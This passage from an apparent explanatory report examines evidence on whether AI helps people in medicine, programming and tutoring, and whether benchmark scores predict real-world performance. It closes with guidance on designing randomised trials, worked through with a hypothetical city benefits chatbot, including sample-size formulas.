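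The AI's ROC AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their errors by 4%, so they could use new information. An ideal decision-maker who combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88, only 0.03 above the AI alone, but the radiologists did not achieve that gain.

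The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that this behaviour best fits a model in which radiologists give the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treat them as independent of what they have seen themselves.

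Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds of illness to 3 to 1, a chance of 75%. The AI also estimates 75%, based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats this estimate as separate evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure, although the estimate added no new information. Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate than they would be without the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight can only waste some of its benefit.

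Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell whether the person or the model was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines the live hospital use of an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

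Trials of doctors using language models have had mixed results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with their usual resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors did not benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

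A 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. A clinician and a customised GPT model assessed each case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly higher than the clinicians who used it. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the summary and how much from a better model.

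A person working with a model can also outperform either one alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with GPT-4o got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and they also outperformed GPT-4o alone. The task and the outcome matter too. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores by 6.5 points on deciding how to manage a patient, but they took about two minutes longer per case. All of these trials used prepared written cases, so participants did not have to find the facts.

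### Health workers liked the advice, but their patients' care barely changed

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Community health workers, who have three years of training, examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

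The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. With the model, the share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points.

Laboratory tests provided an objective check. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative or that the patient's symptoms did not justify, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They missed about as many cases of all three conditions as before. For example, both before and after the advice, about 10% of the patients screened for anaemia had it but the health worker did not order a test for it.

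The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that moved them closer to the physician's choices, although their training for the study had warned them that the model might be wrong.

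Reviewers disagreed about whether the model had improved the plans. Academic doctors reviewed the written records of 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the original plan looked harmful or the two versions differed greatly in expected harm. These doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met the same 59 patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a particular patient would not keep up an intensive treatment. The academics also had no access to anything the health worker had left out of the notes.

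A much larger trial in Kenya also found better notes without clearly better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI that reviewed their records during the consultation. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had found that clinicians made fewer errors with it. In the new trial, experts again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers worked without it.

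After adjustment for differences between the clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, even a trial of more than 9,000 patients can't rule out a modest benefit. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings considered the advice mostly or definitely safe in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

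### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers may misjudge whether AI helps them, even though they can check its work by running it. In a 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the work they believed it had reduced it by 20%. However, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

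These programmers knew their code so well that the AI's output added little, and they spent time checking and correcting it. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to that kind of work. In February 2026, METR reported a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though either figure could be due to chance. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

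### Three trials of AI tutors

A programmer benefits from finishing a task sooner even if they learn nothing, but a student who gets the right answer from a tutor benefits only if they can later manage without the tutor. Mondal and Bhardwaj call it "temporal collapse" when evaluators mistake what a person achieves with AI for a lasting ability.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured what students had learned, with very different results. Google DeepMind's "Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone..." (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, a larger gain than students there typically make in a year. Stronger students gained the most.

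In "One Click Away" (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from the site without the tutor. Students hardly used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about how well it teaches. But for a school deciding whether to buy the tutor, the low use is part of the result.

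Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades at a US university. In "The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring..." (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access, equivalent to an average student falling to about the 36th percentile.

Teachers in Sierra Leone made sure that students used the tutor during lessons, which could explain the contrast with Tennessee. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the product, the subject and what the students would otherwise have had. None of them randomly varied the teacher's role while keeping everything else the same.

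### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening offers a comparison over a longer period, because radiologists have used software to read mammograms since the 1990s. US regulators approved computer-aided detection in 1998 based on laboratory evidence. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

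A 2003 laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows the promise and the main weakness of detection software. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared between two screenings. With the software, the radiologists recognised cancer in 42% of their readings of these women's mammograms, up from 32%. They also recalled 24% of the healthy women for more tests, up from 17%. The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per case.

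A quarter of the women in that study had cancer, compared with closer to 1% in ordinary screening. If the same changes occurred among 1,000 women, ten of whom had cancer, the software would help find one more cancer and send about 70 more healthy women for tests.

The results in practice were worse. A 2007 study by Fenton and others covered 222,135 women at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. NEJM Clinician reports that the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after those seven introduced it. That is 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by about 20% and that the facilities found no more cancers than before. The study was not randomised and only seven facilities adopted the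 software, but a larger follow-up in 2011 again found more recalls without better detection.

Modern AI has done much better in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

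*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear mammogram and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women.

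That 12% difference could be chance, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse, and it succeeded. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider introducing AI-supported screening. The trial tested one product in one country's programme and did not measure whether fewer women died.

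A newer version of the software may not help radiologists much more than the old one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran two versions on past mammograms. The newer one gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. The update had improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. A test that counted both kinds together would show higher accuracy, even though the update would correct few additional mistakes by radiologists.

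### Dividing the work

The older mammography software gave radiologists more to check on every image and left them to judge which marks mattered. In MASAI, the AI also determined which images got a second reader, so part of its benefit did not depend on radiologists agreeing with it. The studies also differed in technology, country and design, so the comparison doesn't prove that the division of work caused the different results.

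Other evidence supports this. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should assign its X-rays, given how the radiologists in their study had performed and what radiologists' time costs. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions, and few to a radiologist who does. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than those in which both did everything. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, with a gain that could have been due to chance.

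People can also succeed with a model without dividing the work. The rheumatology students made every decision themselves and more than doubled their score, probably because they had so much to gain and could recognise a good diagnosis. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* also kept the final decision. Both trials scored diagnoses on paper, where a correct suggestion counts as soon as somebody accepts it. In the Kenyan clinics, a good suggestion could improve the result only if the officer followed it and the patient took the treatment and would not have recovered anyway.

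People may also get better at using advice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, a hospital should assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI. Their participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, evidently too few for them to learn to combine the two correctly.

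## When does a test score predict real-world performance?

A newspaper choosing between three comment filters can compare them on a benchmark in an afternoon. The test costs little, gives every filter the same comments, and anyone can repeat it. The newspaper can't try each filter on its readers for six months, because trials with people are slow and expensive, and two trials rarely have quite the same conditions.

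How useful the score is depends on what the newspaper wants to learn. It may want to know the level of performance (what share of abuse will this filter catch on our site?), the ranking (which filter is best?) or the gain (how much better off will we be than now?). People often treat these three questions as one. Suppose 1,000 abusive comments arrive each day, and moderators working without a filter miss 100 of them.

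| | Recall on the benchmark | Recall on the site | Abusive comments that readers still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators alone | | | 100 |
| Filter A | 80% | 60% | 95 |
| Filter B | 85% | 64% | 93 |
| Filter C | 90% | 69% | 90 |

The benchmark ranks the filters correctly but overstates their recall by about 20 points. It predicts even less accurately how much they reduce the abuse that readers see. An editor relying on the benchmark might expect filter C to catch 90% of the abusive comments that the moderators miss, leaving ten a day for readers to see. But readers see 90, because the filter mostly catches comments that the moderators would have removed anyway.

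Researchers tested seven chatbots both on their websites and through their APIs. The chatbots had similar MMLU scores in both places, but their ranking on the websites was almost unrelated to their ranking through the APIs. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o stayed ahead of the weaker model when people used them, but its lead shrank.

A buyer choosing between products may need only their ranking, but a regulator usually needs to know how well a system performs. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act. A correct ranking wouldn't show this, since even the best system on the market may not be accurate enough.

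### Rebuilt test sets

The best evidence that model rankings hold outside the benchmark comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the field's main benchmark in the 2010s. For almost a decade, researchers adjusted their models to do better on the same public test images. Statisticians advise against this because a model can improve on those images without improving on any others.

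In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether that had happened. They collected images from a similar period on Flickr, the source of the original pictures, hired online workers to label them under the original instructions, and assembled a new test set of 10,000 images. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures.

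Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a model that scored 78.3% on the old images, the formula gives 66.7%, close to its actual score of 67.0%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas later models should have gained little on the new images if years of adjustment had only taught models the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Small choices about which photographs to include therefore affected the models' scores but not their ranking, except among models with nearly equal scores.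 For example, the model that came fourth on the old images, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new ones.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses such results to defend benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual complaints, including that developers game benchmarks and that much does not transfer to the real world. But competition over benchmarks did produce better models, and he thinks it did so because rankings replicate even though scores don't. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His strongest example is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset that its creators made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on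 ImageNet.

That result is more useful to a researcher than to a buyer. It shows that a better way of building models remains better when somebody retrains the model on other data, but a hospital usually buys a model that has already been trained. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied finished models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that higher accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted higher accuracy on changed data, for instance in satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The relation was weaker for tissue samples in the Camelyon17 dataset. All these studies compare one test set with another, and none involved users.

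### Rankings of language models are less stable

Hardt himself thinks the argument is weaker for language models. The ImageNet competitors learned from the same training images, but language models learn from huge and mostly undisclosed collections of web text, so one may have trained on far more material like the test than another. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, also says that rankings are stable only if all the models trained on the same data.

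*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to test similar skills. The paper's remedy is to give every model the same extra training for the benchmark before testing it. This measures a model's potential, which matters to a company that will retrain the model for its own work, but someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs to know how good it is without the extra training.

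*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much familiarity with test problems can inflate a score. A language model turned each problem in a benchmark into a template, with one program to generate new numbers and another to compute the answer. Sixteen leading models were then given fresh versions of the 2024 AIME problems. Average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse. Experts checked the new problems and accepted all of them.

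The fresh versions could also have been harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were, so the researchers ran the same process on two other benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, whose school-level problems are well known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are hard but less widely circulated. It fell only where the problems were both hard and well known, which suggests that the drop came from models' familiarity with the original problems. Rewording alone changes rankings less. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing the questions changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their order.

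### When a better score goes with worse results

A ranking can also reverse when models rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it.

In a well-known example, a model can score well at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays by detecting the drains that doctors insert to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most of the images labelled as pneumothorax in a widely used collection contained a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an AUC of 0.87 on this task overall, 0.94 for images with drains, and 0.77 for images of patients without drains, who still need a diagnosis.

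Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set already have drains. Model A relies on the drain and detects 95% of the cases with one and 50% of the cases without, or 86% overall. Model B relies on the appearance of the lung and detects 80% of both kinds. Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but in an emergency department, where no patient has a drain yet, it detects 50% of cases and model B detects 80%.

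Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in Camelyon17 and in four of five other datasets. They trained thousands of models on Camelyon17's tissue samples, some with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Accuracy on familiar and changed data rose together up to a point, after which models that did better on familiar data did worse on changed data. The reversal disappeared when the researchers looked only at conventionally trained models with equal amounts of training, which may explain why earlier studies had missed it.

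Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues at Stanford went further and blamed the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). Researchers had taken the steady relation between accuracy on familiar and changed data as a sign that spurious cues do little harm. But a changed test set reveals the harm only if the cue stops working or points the other way, and most of the leading datasets they examined apparently lack such a change. To test whether a model ignores spurious cues, the researchers advise choosing benchmarks on which the relation does not hold, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). That is sensible for testing robustness, but it doesn't mean the relation usually fails in practice. That depends on how often real settings reverse a cue, which the datasets can't show.

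A strong overall correlation can also hide a large subset of the new data on which models with higher benchmark scores tend to do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to separate normal images from abnormal ones, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the old collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. The models that scored higher on the old collections did so much better on the remaining images that the overall correlation stayed high. In a test on online comments, a similar subset made up about half of the new data.

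An algorithm had searched for the images that would make the correlation as low as possible, so some reversal was to be expected. The researchers guarded against chance by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another, and random subsets showed no reversal. The selected X-rays looked much like the others. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of the whole collection, so a hospital would struggle to tell in advance which patients a higher-scoring model would serve worse. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), one of the researchers makes a stronger claim, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data, but a correlation of −0.60 shows only that higher-scoring models tended to do worse on those images.

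*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that medical models which read both images and text can fail on a particular diagnosis even when their average accuracy looks good.

### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

*ChatBench* found a correlation of about 0.45 between a model's own accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people who used the model to answer it. This correlation is across questions, so it doesn't show which model is better.

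The square of 0.45 is about 0.20, so differences in score would account for a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Someone who forecast each system's outcome from its score would have a typical error only 11% smaller than someone who predicted the average every time. If a buyer compared two systems, the chance that the one with the higher score also had the better outcome would be:

1/2 + arcsin(0.45) / π ≈ 65%

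If benchmark scores and real-world performance had a correlation of 0.9, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen systems would also perform better in use 86% of the time. With a correlation of 0.45, a buyer who took the top scorer out of ten could expect real-world performance about 0.7 standard deviations above average, better than roughly three-quarters of systems. That makes the benchmark useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a poor basis for rejecting a system that scored slightly lower.

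A correlation between test scores and real-world performance doesn't show how well systems perform in use or how large a gain to expect. It would stay the same if every system did 20 points worse in use, or if every difference between systems in use shrank by half. The estimate is also often uncertain. With 20 systems, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.74.

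### Do benchmarks predict what people prefer?

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of chatbots with the chatbots' scores on 160 benchmarks in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. The ratings came from 2,104 paid annotators, who compared the chatbots' answers with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 conversations. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, but those for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers were mostly negative.

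The study had many participants but only four chatbots, all different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Larger versions tend to do better at most things, so nearly any two measures of quality would rise together. With four data points, a correlation also has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that benchmarks can distinguish small models from large ones than that they can distinguish competing products.

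Studies of other languages suggest that a test's content strongly affects how well it predicts performance. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark results with people's judgements of chatbots in Basque. Basque benchmarks had rank correlations above 0.80 with those judgements, and the correlations were especially high for benchmarks written in Basque rather than translated into it. English benchmarks had no significant correlation with the judgements, and Spanish benchmarks had none on average.

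*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared models' scores on multilingual tests with their ratings on LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Scores on two multilingual benchmarks had slight to moderate negative correlations with the ratings. One of these benchmarks contained translated AIME problems, and its scores closely followed the models' scores in English, so it mostly measured mathematics. Scores on a third test, in which models translate a text into another language and back, had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. The p-values in the paper match a comparison of only six models, and with six models a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models. The result is promising, but adding a seventh model could change it considerably.

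Predicting the public's average vote is also different from predicting what a particular person will like. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was formerly known. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. This large gap suggests that each user cast too few votes for a reliable ranking, so users' tastes probably differ less than the 0.04 implies.

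Correcting a test's questions doesn't necessarily make its scores better at predicting performance elsewhere. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four popular tests of common sense, corrected versions of those four tests, and eight other tasks that also need common sense. The corrected versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and were no better at predicting performance on the other tasks. After allowing for model size and general ability, the tests consistently helped to predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, such as tracking a character's false beliefs, and they predicted performance on sarcasm poorly.

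Developers can instead change how much each question counts toward a benchmark score. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) did this for 4,576 models and got rankings closer to a set of preferences. But those preferences came from reward models, programs that learn to imitate human ratings, so the method still needs testing against people's own preferences. None of these studies measured whether anyone adopted a model or completed a task with it.

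### Surrogate endpoints

A drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. They need evidence that treatments which lower blood pressure also reduce strokes, not just that people with high blood pressure have more strokes, because a drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients. In a large trial, the drug clofibrate lowered cholesterol, but more of the men who took it died than of those who took a placebo.

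Most benchmark studies only compare many models at one moment, which gives weaker evidence than replacing one system with another and recording the change in both score and outcome. Amazon and Booking.com have both made the stronger kind of comparison. Amazon's comparisons of ranking models gave it good reason to trust its best offline metrics when choosing the next model, but Booking.com's gave it no good reason to trust its own.

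A test score is a trustworthy surrogate for a real-world outcome if the outcome changed with the score in several past replacements, the next system will have similar users and work, and developers have not started training for the score itself. The new system's higher score must also come from the same kind of improvement as before. Suppose the newspaper has upgraded its comment filter five times. Each version recognised more insults, and each time recall rose and complaints fell. The sixth version, a large language model, has higher recall again, partly because its training data included the test comments. But it takes several seconds to judge each comment, and readers see the abuse in the meantime, so complaints may rise despite the higher score.

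Teney and colleagues saw a relation change this way when they trained models with an unusual method. Much of the evidence that scores predict outcomes comes from closely related systems, such as the four sizes of Llama 2 or the five settings of one model in OTTO's experiment. A company that switches to a different kind of model would have to measure the outcome again.

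## How can evaluations with real people be designed?

The most direct way to measure a product's effect on a real-world outcome is a randomised trial with its users. Suppose a city is deciding whether to offer residents a chatbot that advises on benefits for food, rent and disability. The city already has a website and a phone line, and it knows that many residents who qualify for help never apply.

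### Choosing users and outcomes

The city must first decide whether the chatbot is for its own caseworkers or for residents. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. If the chatbot is for residents, the city's trial needs participants who resemble its claimants, including those who have only a phone or struggle with English.

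People who represent a system's users are hard to recruit. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) interviewed ten people about a chatbot for SNAP, the US food-benefits programme. It recruited them on a Reddit forum about SNAP and accepted only people who had faced at least one rejection, so they knew the system first-hand. But nine of the ten had a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5. Such a sample does little harm in interviews that explore how people think, but it could badly distort an estimate of how much a chatbot helps.

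Suppose the city's chatbot raises the share of correct decisions by 8 points among people who are confident online and not at all among everyone else. If half of all claimants are confident online, the average gain is 4 points, but a trial in which 90% of participants are confident online would find a gain of 7.2 points. The city can reduce this problem by recruiting at benefits offices and by letter as well as online, and by reporting each group's results separately.

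The city should mainly measure whether people who qualify receive the money and whether people who don't qualify avoid a pointless application. Awards can take months, so the city also needs an earlier measure. A week after each person seeks help, an experienced adviser could interview them and judge whether they know what to claim and what to do next. The adviser should not know which kind of help the person had.

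The city should also record missed deadlines, time spent and calls to staff, because a chatbot could improve one of these and worsen another. But the city should name one main outcome in advance. With ten unrelated outcomes and a 5% risk of a false positive on each, a chatbot with no effect would appear to affect at least one of them about 40% of the time.

Users' opinions are the easiest outcome to collect, and some researchers collect nothing else. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 39 systems in which people work with a language model. Of the 25 papers that quantified a system's effect on a task, eight reported only users' ratings.

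### A fair comparison

The control group should get the help residents get now, which is the website and the phone line. Compared with a group that had no help at all, almost any chatbot would look useful.

This choice also answers much of the ethical objection that a control group denies help to people in need. Nobody loses help they already had, and the city doesn't yet know whether the chatbot is better. In the medical trial with 1,298 people, the control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users. The city can offer the chatbot to the control group after the trial, and it can appoint someone independent to end the trial early if either group comes to harm.

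The group using the chatbot needs protection too. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with a social chatbot, participants learned only afterwards that the chatbot might give incorrect information. Waiting until afterwards may be acceptable in a 15-minute experiment, but people deciding whether to claim rent support need to know before they start that the chatbot may be wrong.

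A computer then assigns each volunteer at random to the chatbot or to the existing help. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as persistence. The city must compare everyone it assigned, including people who never opened the chatbot. If it left them out, it would compare the more motivated members of the chatbot group with everyone in the other group.

The groups can still influence each other's results. Some people in the control group will ask ChatGPT on their own, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. The city should therefore ask everyone what help they used. The chatbot may also make the phone line less busy, so the control group gets through faster. *Due Process on Hold*, which treats access to SNAP as a queueing problem, notes that AI could shorten service times in this way. The trial would miss that benefit because both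 groups would share it. The city could measure it by randomising whole offices with separate phone lines, but that would take many more people.

The last measurements come after people have stopped using the chatbot. After six months, the city can check who is receiving money, and at the next renewal it can see how people manage without the chatbot. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure this unassisted performance because people can come to rely on a tool and lose skills. Losing skills matters less with benefits advice than with tutoring, as long as the city keeps the chatbot running.

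### What each condition reveals

The city can find out where the chatbot's help gets lost if it also tests the chatbot without residents. Advisers write up each participant's full circumstances and give them to the chatbot, so that all conditions cover similar cases. Suppose the results are these:

| Condition | Correct decisions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 80% | How well the chatbot applies the rules |
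| Residents with the existing help | 43% | What the city achieves now |
| Residents with the chatbot | 48% | What the city would achieve by releasing it |

The city should decide whether to release the chatbot based on the 5-point gain over the existing help. The developers can use the 32-point difference between the model alone and residents with the chatbot to decide what to improve. The model applies the rules fairly well on its own, so better questions and clearer replies would probably help more than further training on benefits law. If the model alone had scored only 50%, and residents with the chatbot still scored 48%, further training would probably help more.

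In a strict user-alone condition, as in *ChatBench*, people would have no access to the website or phone line, as well as no chatbot. That would show what the chatbot adds to people's own knowledge, but not what it adds to the city's existing advice.

### Changing the model and the interface together

Suppose the developers now have a newer model and a new interface in which the chatbot asks about the resident's circumstances before giving advice. They could test one change and then the other, or test both at once with a two-by-two experiment, which randomly assigns people to the four combinations of old or new model and old or new interface.

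| Correct decisions | Resident leads the conversation | Chatbot asks questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 48% | 51% |
| New model | 50% | 63% |

With the old interface, the new model adds 2 points. With the current model, the new interface adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the new model with the new interface would reach 53%, but it reaches 63%. The extra 10 points are the interaction effect:

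(63 − 50) − (51 − 48) = 13 − 3 = 10

The new interface adds 13 points with the new model but only 3 with the current one, perhaps because the current model makes poor use of the answers it collects. Developers who tested each change separately against the existing product would have seen gains of 2 points from the new model and 3 from the new interface, and might have dropped both.

An interaction can also be negative. If the new model alone raised the result to 58%, the new interface alone raised it to 57%, and both together raised it to only 59%, the two changes would mostly be solving the same problem. The city could then choose whichever was cheaper.

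### How many people does a trial need?

Before recruiting anyone, the city has to decide how small an improvement it wants to detect. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ is the share of correct decisions with the existing help and p₂ the share with the chatbot, then:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

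The 7.85 comes from 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting a rise from 43% to 48% takes 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.250) / 0.05², or about 1,550 people per group. Detecting a rise from 43% to 53% takes only about 390 per group, because doubling the effect cuts the required number to roughly a quarter.

Low use therefore means the trial needs more participants. If the chatbot helps its users by 10 points but half of the people assigned to it never open it, the groups differ by only 5 points on average, and the city needs 1,550 people per group instead of 390. If the advisers also can reach only 80% of the participants for an interview, the city has to recruit about 1,940 per group.

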